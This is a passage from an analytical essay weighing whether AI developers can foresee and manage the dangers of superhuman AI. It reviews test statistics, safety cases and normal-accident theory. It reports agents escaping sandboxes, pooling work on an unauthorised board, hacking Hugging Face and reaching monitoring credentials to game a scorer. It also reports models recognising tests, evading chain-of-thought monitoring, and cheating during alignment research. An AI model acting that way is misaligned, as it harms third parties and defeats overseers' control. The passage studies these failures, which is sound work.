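Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, also thought that a guarantee was infeasible, but he drew an optimistic conclusion. In 2010 he published a reply to what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. The reply, which IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reposted, says that he had never seen a clear argument for this idea, so he constructed one from four premises:

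- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly.
- Human values are fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon lose respect for them.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very quickly, and humans will have little hope of stopping it.
- Such a rapid rise will probably produce a machine with no respect for human life, unless it started from a provably friendly design.

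Goertzel found the first premise plausible but thought that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He doubted that values were fragile, because human values had changed repeatedly and survived. He expected a gradual path to a rapid rise. He saw no way to estimate the odds in the fourth premise, and wrote that showing something frightening is possible is very different from showing it is likely.

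He proposed building early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot servants, studying their ethics as well as their intelligence, and developing a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go on, pause or build a machine guardian. He warned that delay also had downsides, because advanced AI could help cure diseases.

Researchers have since been able to do much of what Goertzel proposed, because they have had years of increasingly capable systems to study and no early system improved itself beyond human control overnight. But his method doesn't show that what is true of these weaker systems will remain true of a superintelligence, and without that, experiments on them can't support conclusions about one.

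### Yudkowsky and Soares on the laboratories

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accuse AI laboratories of unfounded hope and compare them to alchemists, who had grand ambitions but no theory of what they were doing. They argue that engineers understand the process that adjusts a neural network's billions of numbers, but not the resulting numbers. In their view, engineers grow an AI rather than design it in the usual sense.

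In their view, training a system to behave well does not make it want what its trainers want. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought sugary, high-energy food. Humans then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Seeking sweetness had reliably led people to energy only while such sweeteners did not exist. An AI's goals could similarly match its developers' wishes during training but diverge from them once it had new options.

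They also argue that developers get only one real attempt, because a method tested only on systems too weak to kill everyone must then work on a system that can. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair after launch.

Evolution shows that such a mismatch can happen, but it had no way to inspect the brains it produced or correct them partway through. Developers can do some of both. The comparison with a space probe is fair if capabilities jump, but weaker if each model is only slightly more capable than the last. Yudkowsky and Soares have good grounds for saying that no laboratory has shown its methods will work on a superintelligence. Being nearly certain that the methods will fail requires more evidence, so a reader can accept their criticism of the laboratories without accepting the claim in their book's title.

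### What a clean test record can show

Many people would trust an AI system if it had passed enough tests. Suppose a system passes 10,000 independent trials without a failure. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*) to the power of 10,000, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.0003. With 95% confidence, then, the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000.

A rate of 3 in 10,000 still means about 300 failures in a million uses. To bring the bound down to one failure in a million uses, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure. That bound might be low enough for a system whose failures are rude emails, but not for one whose failure could cause an irreversible disaster.

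Even this modest bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble later use. Ten thousand rewordings of a hundred basic scenarios may provide little more evidence than a hundred trials would.

The bound also fails if the system behaves differently when it is tested. Recent models can often tell a test from real use. Suppose a system recognises 99% of 10,000 tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 100 trials then show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and 100 clean trials bound the failure rate at about 3 in 100, or 30,000 failures in a million uses. In guidelines published in September 2026, OpenAI tells developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set limits beyond which work must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

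A system that behaves the same way in tests and in real use can still fail in situations the tests left out. If such situations make up 1% of real uses, and the system fails in half of them, it will fail 5,000 times in a million uses. OpenAI found something like this in 2026, when its staff began using a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier evaluations had not captured. Because the failures were survivable, the company was able to pause access and write new tests.

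### The case for optimism

The optimists' plan is for developers to align superintelligence in stages, using today's models to help align slightly better ones, then using those to help align the next generation. The hope, as Bowkis and colleagues describe it, is that if the gap between generations is small, the current models and the humans working with them will be able to do the research needed to cross it.

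The best evidence that AI models can do some of this work comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of AI agents try to reduce ten failures in a small language model, one at a time. The failures included deception, flattery, power seeking and exploiting a faulty measure of success. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score on three to five public tests. It kept trying for up to 48 hours.

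The score measured how much a method closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. A method that raised honesty from 60% to 80%, for example, closed half the gap. The researchers combined the scores so that a method had to improve the results on every test to earn anything, and they disqualified methods that significantly reduced general ability.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven failures for which humans had made proposals. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts.

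In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% in an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is close to what the optimists' plan requires, since a weaker model did much of the work of aligning a stronger one.

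But the improvements were partial. In some runs on flattery, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, though the researchers caught these and none became a reported method. Above all, researchers already knew how to measure every failure. Chen and colleagues say the results may not extend to research that is hard to check, and they did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

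Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could go wrong in the research that is hard to check, even if no AI agent is trying to sabotage it. Developers can't measure alignment directly, because they can't put a dangerous system in a position to do great harm and see what happens. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply, which people often get wrong. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that humans are least likely to notice, so a team could become confident that a misaligned system was safe. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light until experiments corrected them, but there might not be time to correct a mistake about a superintelligence.

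### Better behaviour and weaker monitoring

The developers' ratings of their newest models have also improved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. It was also better at staying within what users had authorised.

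The same document reports that Astra is harder to monitor. Developers watch for bad intentions partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra's chain of thought is a less reliable guide than Sol's, and in some tests Astra evaded monitoring when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from such tests, so it doesn't show that Astra hides things without being told to.

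The two findings have to be read together, because fewer flags can mean less misbehaviour or less detection. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of one model's serious misbehaviour and raises 100 flags, then catches only 40% of the next model's and raises 50. Both models have misbehaved 125 times. Astra improved on several different tests, which suggests that much of the improvement is real. But each fall in monitorability makes the next good rating less informative.

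Some outside experts worry more about Astra's successors. They fear that other companies will copy and extend the model's design until nobody can follow an AI model's reasoning at all (Fortune, 2026). Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

OpenAI does not claim to have solved alignment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that during research the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", and so depends heavily on isolating its models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on their proposal to limit superintelligence. People who say this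 expect to succeed by means they do not yet have. Their expectation does not rest on faith alone, because new evidence can make it more or less reasonable.

### Safety cases

Several researchers want developers to replace general assurances with safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

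A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe if we release it to these users", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The developer might argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would not try. A safety case improves on trust because a critic can point to the exact step that fails. As models improve, though, developers can no longer argue that the models are too weak. The case for controls then depends on monitoring, and the case that the model would not try depends on alignment tests that the model may recognise.

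Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000. But if all three assume that the model doesn't recognise when it is being tested, and there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false and makes all three conclusions wrong, that chance is at least 1 in 20. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared errors to be more common when copies of one AI model do the research.

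OpenAI now uses safety cases, but in September it called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Each generation of models can have new abilities, so a safety case for one may not apply to the next. No safety case can yet show that a superintelligence would be safe, because the evidence would have to come from weaker systems, and nobody has established which findings would hold for much stronger ones.

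Altman and Brockman want every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would focus on whether humans can still monitor the models. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Pachocki concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify them.

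## The argument that developers will foresee and manage the dangers

Most people who are relaxed about superhuman AI have never read a safety case. They expect developers to deal with its dangers as engineers have dealt with the dangers of cars, lifts and aeroplanes. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers do not want their systems to cause disasters.
2. They test a system before they release it.
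3. Capability grows gradually enough for small failures to come before large ones.
4. People can correct the mistakes that get through.

The conclusion is that developers will probably prevent superhuman AI from doing catastrophic harm.

Chalmers's argument for the singularity needs every step to hold. The argument that developers will manage the dangers does not, because testing, gradual growth and correction can partly replace one another. For example, if tests caught every dangerous fault, sudden growth in capability would not matter, and if people could undo every mistake, poor testing would be harmful but never fatal. A critic therefore has to show that these safeguards could fail together. Good motives are harder to replace, because somebody has to want to run the tests and correct the mistakes, or a government has to force them to.

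### Who makes the argument

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argues mainly that developers would test a powerful AI before giving it control. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he called the usual disaster scenarios self-refuting because they assume that people are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI and yet would "give it control of the universe without testing how it works". His advice about a malevolent computer that nobody could switch off was "Don't build one." He also wrote that he knew of no projects to build AGI, though DeepMind and OpenAI were both pursuing it by then.

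Pinker relies on open societies as well as developers. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay from the same period, he argues that these societies have laws, norms and institutions that adapt technology to human purposes. He held the same view of the dangers in March 2023, when Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* quoted his complaint that people who worry about them pile one dubious assumption on another.

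LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe as they develop it. In May 2024 he wrote that nobody could have made long-haul jets safe in 1925, before the turbojet was invented, and that decades of careful refinement later made them safe without any magical recipe. He still holds this view. The comparison is a good reason to doubt safety plans for machines that nobody knows how to build. But aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and regulators made airlines act on the findings, and engineers could not learn this way from an AI failure that left nobody alive to investigate it.

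Sotala and Yampolskiy cite two older versions of the argument. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher, and a co-author argued that the dangers of AGI would be no worse than those of other technologies. Bryson still regards AI as a product that its makers are responsible for, but she wants the law to enforce that responsibility, so her position doesn't depend on trusting them. Blay Whitby, a British philosopher, pointed out that the most intelligent people have not usually acquired the most authority, and he expected computers to assist humans without replacing them. His argument dates from the 1990s, so it isn't a judgement on current systems. It also overlooks delegation, since a computer doesn't need to win authority if people give it the work because it is fast and cheap.

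The best-known estimate comes from Rohin Shah, who was a doctoral student at Berkeley in August 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, the interviewers asked how likely things were to go well by default, without extra safety research by people like him. He said 80 to 90%, leaning towards 90%, and stressed that this was a rough guess. It covered only the risk from AI systems that pursue their own goals against human interests, not misuse. It also assumed that ordinary AI researchers would fix safety problems as they appeared, so it did not estimate what would happen if nobody worked on safety.

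Shah now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 he told Wiblin, on a podcast from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but that no argument had convinced him to expect it by default. He said he took little comfort from how well current models behave. He became worried because superhuman systems would be hard to oversee, and current systems don't yet pose that problem.

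Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are often grouped with these optimists. "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay they continue to defend, predicts that AI will transform the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly and regulators demand evidence before allowing them in hospitals or aircraft. They think people can control advanced AI with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access.

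But Narayanan and Kapoor place much less trust in developers than in everyone else. They argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as in email filters, because a model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a salesman from a fraudster. They also accept that market incentives can fail, as happened with social media, and want regulators to step in. Their essay is evidence for gradual growth and for correction, but citing it as a reason to leave safety to the AI companies misreads it.

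### Developers' interests and everyone else's

Almost nobody disputes that developers want to avoid disasters, but they can still have an incentive to take too much risk, because a company bears only part of the harm it causes. Suppose that releasing a model a month early is worth $100 million to a company and carries a 1% chance of an accident that costs society $50 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, so waiting would be better for society. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion, its own expected loss is only $50 million, and it expects to gain from releasing early.

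Shah replied that the risk of human extinction gives developers a strong reason to be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. This reply doesn't cover smaller catastrophes, which a company's owners might survive in comfort. It also assumes that developers who share an interest in survival will agree about the risk. Suppose ten developers could each release the same dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The most optimistic developer decides for everybody, even though all ten are trying to be careful. Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

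Competition makes careful developers less patient. In 2019 Shah doubted that companies or countries would race ahead with no thought for safety, because capabilities improve continuously and nobody can say at any point that they have won. He was a little more worried about a world in which the United States and China both believed that whoever reached AGI first would win everything. But companies can face commercial pressure even when there is no point at which one of them wins, because a company that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers to its rivals in the meantime.

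Even a company that cares about safety may struggle to act on it. Shah told Wiblin that DeepMind's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as speed, following instructions and speaking many languages. A change meant to make it safer can unexpectedly damage any of these, so a company can make only a few safety improvements at a time. Shah says the companies care, but he advises outsiders to treat them as "apathetic" and to bring them exact proposals that won't harm the product.

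He also thinks a company can always get out of a public commitment if it wants to, and that research changes too quickly for fixed promises to be wise. He would prefer expert outside auditors with real access to the companies. An outsider with no reason to trust the companies' judgement would want those auditors even more, because careless companies would benefit from the flexibility as much as careful ones.

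### What developers can foresee

Pinker treats giving an AI system control as a single decision that no sane person would make without testing. But people could also give up control through thousands of small decisions, each after a successful test. They might let a system read their email, then answer it, then make payments. Every step could be reasonable, yet nobody would have tested the final arrangement as a whole.

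People can also be clever enough to build something without knowing what to test it for. Around 1930, chemists introduced CFCs as a safe refrigerant because they were neither toxic nor flammable. The tests were sound, but nobody checked the gases' effect on the ozone layer until the 1970s. Governments later agreed to phase them out. The case supports the optimists' view that people can correct their mistakes, but not that they will foresee them, and correction was possible because the damage built up over decades.

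AI researchers have had a similar surprise on a smaller scale. A few years ago, Shah says, many of them wanted to train models on more writing about alignment to help the models contribute to alignment research. By late 2025 most favoured removing such material, because a model might learn from it to act like a malicious AI or to evade the safeguards it describes. The researchers noticed the problem and changed their minds, but a developer who had followed the best advice of 2022 or 2023 would have been doing what experts now warn against.

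In *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah says that his team usually looks only three months to five years ahead. This limit is reasonable if each new danger becomes visible at least that long before it becomes serious.

Deception is the main threat to that condition, because a system that recognises tests can pass them and still be unsafe. In 2019 Shah thought that any AI takeover would almost certainly involve deception, and he found it hard to believe that nobody would have caught AI systems deceiving people in earlier, less dangerous cases. Developers will probably catch clumsy early attempts, but how they respond matters more. Penalising every deception they detect may train the system to be honest, or it may remove only the kinds they know how to detect, and both results would look the same on their tests. Shah acknowledged in 2025 that a system might behave well until it had the power to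 succeed, and that safety methods have to work both before and after that point.

### Whether small failures come first

Shah relies most on the premise that AI capabilities will grow gradually. He said in 2019 that he would put the chance of doom at about 70%, or perhaps more, if the best AI system went from below human level to far above it in a week. He expected something more like a system twice as capable as a human, then three times, then four. Early systems would then fail in ways that people survive, and researchers would learn from the failures. His example was unfairness in AI systems, which led to much research once people noticed it.

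Progress that is "gradual" in Shah's sense could still be fast. He now expects capability to keep rising smoothly in proportion to the computing power and labour that go into it. But if AI systems did the labour, computing power and labour could both increase very quickly. A government would have ten years to respond to ten equal steps in capability if each took a year, but less than one year if each took a month. Shah thinks an intelligence explosion would probably take years, and that AI would speed up technical safety research along with everything else. He is less hopeful about laws and institutions, because the people who run them may not want to use AI to work faster.

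Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, has argued that capabilities will probably grow much faster in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research, according to 80,000 Hours. If he is right, growth could still be gradual in Shah's sense, but people would have less time to act on warning signs. Yampolskiy and a co-author argue that even ten or twenty years would be short, given how many parts of society would have to adapt. They compare waiting for failures to buying a fire extinguisher once the house is burning. This comparison is unfair to Shah, who expects many smaller failures first and is already working on safety measures.

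Smooth growth in capability also doesn't guarantee smooth changes in behaviour. Shah says that a model's tendency to do harm can shift considerably from one version to the next, because it depends on details of the later stages of training. A developer could predict the next model's capabilities fairly accurately and still be surprised by how it uses them.

In some scenarios, only small failures come before the disaster, and none is bad enough to make anybody stop. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines two. In one, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity, economic disruption and lost rights slowly weaken society until it collapses. In the other, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, AI systems gradually replace people in the economy, culture and government, until institutions no longer need humans or serve them. Shah had mentioned a similar possibility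 in 2019, in which people gradually hand over power to systems that never deceive them.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both scenarios include feedback that makes each harm worse but none that slows it down, as if people would watch their own decline without resisting. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Europe, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, so the same decline is unlikely to happen everywhere at once. Jedlička also suggests that fear of a singularity could provoke a political upheaval that prevents it.

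This is a strong objection to treating gradual decline as inevitable, but it gives little reason to trust developers. In Jedlička's examples, workers, voters and legislators correct the course, often against the companies' wishes. They can also lose, as the machine-breakers did. Jedlička also warns that the many cases of societies escaping technological traps may mislead us through survivorship bias, because a society that failed to escape a fatal trap would not be here to draw the lesson.

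His argument also raises a difficulty for Pinker, who trusts institutions but dislikes the warnings that prompt them to act. The introduction to Pinker's essay lists the Y2K bug, which people feared would crash computers on 1 January 2000, among history's exaggerated disaster stories. Very little crashed, but programmers had spent years repairing software because of those warnings, so the lack of crashes doesn't by itself show that the danger was exaggerated.

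### Checkpoints for intervention

Another version of the argument counts the occasions on which people could still say no. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from articles and interviews by several critics. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, they write, people would have to pass a series of checkpoints:

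- Building the superintelligence in the first place.
- Giving up control of the resources it needs, such as energy and chips.
- Automating the whole economy.
- Giving it access to weapons of mass destruction.
- Failing to shut it down once it became a threat.

On this argument, people can intervene at each checkpoint and so prevent the disaster. One group of researchers discussed by Swoboda and colleagues adds that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity, since it would depend on people for power and hardware much as people depend on plants for oxygen. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, put the argument more bluntly in 2016, asking whether humans wouldn't notice an AI that was exterminating them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he was thinking mostly of malicious users.

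Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after the creation of a superintelligence are nearly worthless. By definition, it would surpass humans at planning, persuasion and hacking. It could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. It could also make itself so necessary to power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage.

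They have more hope for the decision whether to build one, but people would have to recognise the danger and then agree to stop. Models sometimes gain abilities that their developers did not predict, and experts disagree about the risks. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, no leading company joined. OpenAI paused access to its model for long tasks in 2026, after the model misbehaved. This pause shows that a company can respond to a fault it has seen in its own product, but it is much harder to get every competitor to stop because of a danger that some of them doubt.

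Swoboda and colleagues make their case easier by assuming that the system is already superintelligent at every later checkpoint. If capability grows gradually, people will face versions of those decisions much earlier, such as how much of the economy to automate, while the systems are weaker than humans and people can still switch them off. The later checkpoints are therefore more useful than Swoboda and colleagues allow, provided that people use them early.

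A simpler weakness is that the argument's conclusion is only that humans *can* prevent the disaster, while trust in developers requires that they *will*. Smokers can quit at any cigarette, but many never do. Similarly, Pinker's advice not to build a dangerous machine may not stop people who want the machine's benefits and believe it is safe.

Correction becomes even harder when the supervisors are less able than the system. A beginner can see that a chess master has won but not whether a particular move was sound. People could likewise see that an AI-designed bridge was standing without being able to check the design. Shah expects that humans may have to rely on other AI systems to follow a superhuman system's reasoning. This could work if the checking systems are trustworthy and don't share the blind spots of the system they check. The leading companies all have broadly similar plans for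 keeping a superintelligence under control. One researcher, whom Reed interviewed in June 2026, thinks the plans could work but says nobody has a strong argument that they will.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that the worst accidents often come from combinations of small faults. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which no single fault would have caused. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a control room light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They also concluded from other instruments that the reactor contained too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

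Perrow thought such accidents were bound to happen eventually in systems with both interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tight coupling, where one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. He doubted that more safety devices would solve the problem, because each device adds new parts that can interact.

Combinations of quirks are hard to test because they far outnumber the quirks themselves. A system with 100 quirks, each harmless on its own, has 4,950 pairs. If one pair in a thousand is dangerous, the system contains about five dangerous pairs, and testing the quirks separately will find none of them.

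Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong. Crews on American aircraft carriers launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck, with fuel and bombs close by, and have few serious accidents. The researchers attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting mistakes without fear of punishment. The crews follow strict orders in routine work, but in an emergency the person who knows most takes charge, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Researchers call such groups high-reliability organisations.

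The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to favour the reliability researchers but found a series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm there signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, though no weapon had gone off by accident.

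Advanced AI seems likely to have both of Perrow's features. Many AI agents can act on each other's output within seconds, and thousands of copies of one model can make the same mistake at the same time. Developers could still adopt the habits of a carrier crew, and some of those habits, such as letting any employee stop a dangerous training run, would be easy to adopt. But carrier crews became reliable by repeating the same operations thousands of times with familiar equipment, and they had no commercial competitors pushing them to work faster. AI developers replace their models every few months, and the next model may behave in ways nobody has practised for.

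### Two numbers and an assumption

If an AI system has 100 dangerous faults and its developers have a 99% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, they have a 37% chance of catching all 100 (0.99 to the power of 100) and a 63% chance of missing at least one. If only 1% of the missed faults do irreversible harm and people can correct the rest, each fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing irreversible harm, and the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 1%.

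A pessimist could correctly stress the 63% and an optimist the 1%. The result depends heavily on two assumed numbers, the share of faults that developers catch and the share of missed faults that are irreversible.

| Faults caught | Missed faults that are irreversible | Chance that at least one fault slips through | Chance of irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | 10% |
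| 90% | 1% | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Even the most favourable row covers only one system. If each of ten successive generations of AI has 100 new faults, the chance of irreversible harm rises from 1% for one generation to about 10% across all ten. Pinker's confidence in testing amounts to a belief that developers catch nearly every fault. LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on the belief that very few of the missed faults cause irreversible harm.

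Both numbers also depend on the assumption that faults are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that a shared blind spot hides all 100 faults, and that otherwise the developers catch every one. They still catch each fault 99% of the time, and the overall chance of irreversible harm falls a little, to about 0.6%. But the developers get no warning from smaller failures, because either no faults slip through or all 100 do. If all 100 do, there is a 63% chance that at least one is irreversible. A long record without failures would then be poor evidence of how bad the first failure will be.

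It would be worse if the more dangerous faults were also harder to detect. Suppose that one of the 100 faults is irreversible, and that developers catch it only half the time because a capable system conceals it. If they catch each of the other 99 faults 99.5% of the time, their overall rate is still 99%, but the chance of irreversible harm is now 50%.

Developers need to know how common irreversible faults are among those they have missed. They can't learn this by studying the faults they have caught, because few of those would be irreversible. Shah expects dangerous faults to become visible first in weaker systems, where people can study and repair them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst fault to stay hidden until the system is too strong for anyone to repair.

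## What developers have foreseen and missed so far

Shah expects dangerous faults to appear first in weaker systems, which is easier to check than Yudkowsky and Soares's fear that the worst fault will stay hidden. In 2026, AI models at several companies broke into other people's computers. For each failure, we can ask whether anyone had named the danger in advance, who noticed the failure, how long that took, and what the developer did next.

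### If-then commitments

Developers name dangers in advance mainly in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches them. These frameworks consist mainly of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. Such a commitment is easy to make while models are weak, and it settles the response before anyone has a finished product to sell.

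OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each kind of danger, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September. The framework seems to have affected its plans. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks after a security incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. The company had identified a danger, tested for it and slowed down before the release. But its models went from High to Critical in about seven months, which is little time to build stronger safeguards.

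Testing itself can also be dangerous. To learn whether a model has crossed a threshold, developers measure what it can do without the safeguards in customers' versions, so the model is least restricted when they know least about it. OpenAI used the model mainly responsible for the worst incident of 2026 only for research and never planned to release it, so a rule about releases would not have prevented the incident. OpenAI has since decided to revise its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

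Companies can also weaken their commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* instead sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

A serious argument for this change is that if a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most capable systems. But the new condition excuses a company from pausing in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. If three companies with this policy are level, none has a lead, so none will pause, even if all three would prefer that everyone did.

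The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all recently weakened or abandoned the "red lines" at which they had promised to stop, according to *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun. The institute worries that each retreat puts pressure on other companies to follow.

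### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents, running commands on a computer for long periods without human help. Each agent had a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet and away from most other agents. Agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

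METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

Many of the agents had a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they kept looking for a way to get a passing score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

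METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the automatic scorer worked. Most of them already had the right answer by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would reject an answer obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI had foreseen part of the danger. Researchers had known for a decade that AI systems exploit faulty measures of success, and the sandboxes existed in case agents did something harmful. In a July post about a model built for long tasks, OpenAI wrote that the model often looked for ways around the limits of its sandbox, where earlier models had stopped. But its precautions did not prevent hundreds of separate agents from pooling their work through a service they all used to install software.

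The company also had several warnings:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm about the board. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- **4 July:** The agents' activity crashed the shared service. Security staff repaired it, and by 8 July the tests had resumed and agents were back on the internet.
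- **11 July:** The attack on Hugging Face began.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had caught an attack by an AI agent. It did not know whose agent it was, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts.
- **19 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the attack the next day.

Different people saw different warnings, and nobody put them together in time. The leaders who dealt with the crash did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with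 hindsight from the incident.

Axios reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. But the damage could have been worse, because agents with access to those credentials might have been able to interfere with the monitoring.

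### Anthropic's undetected breaches

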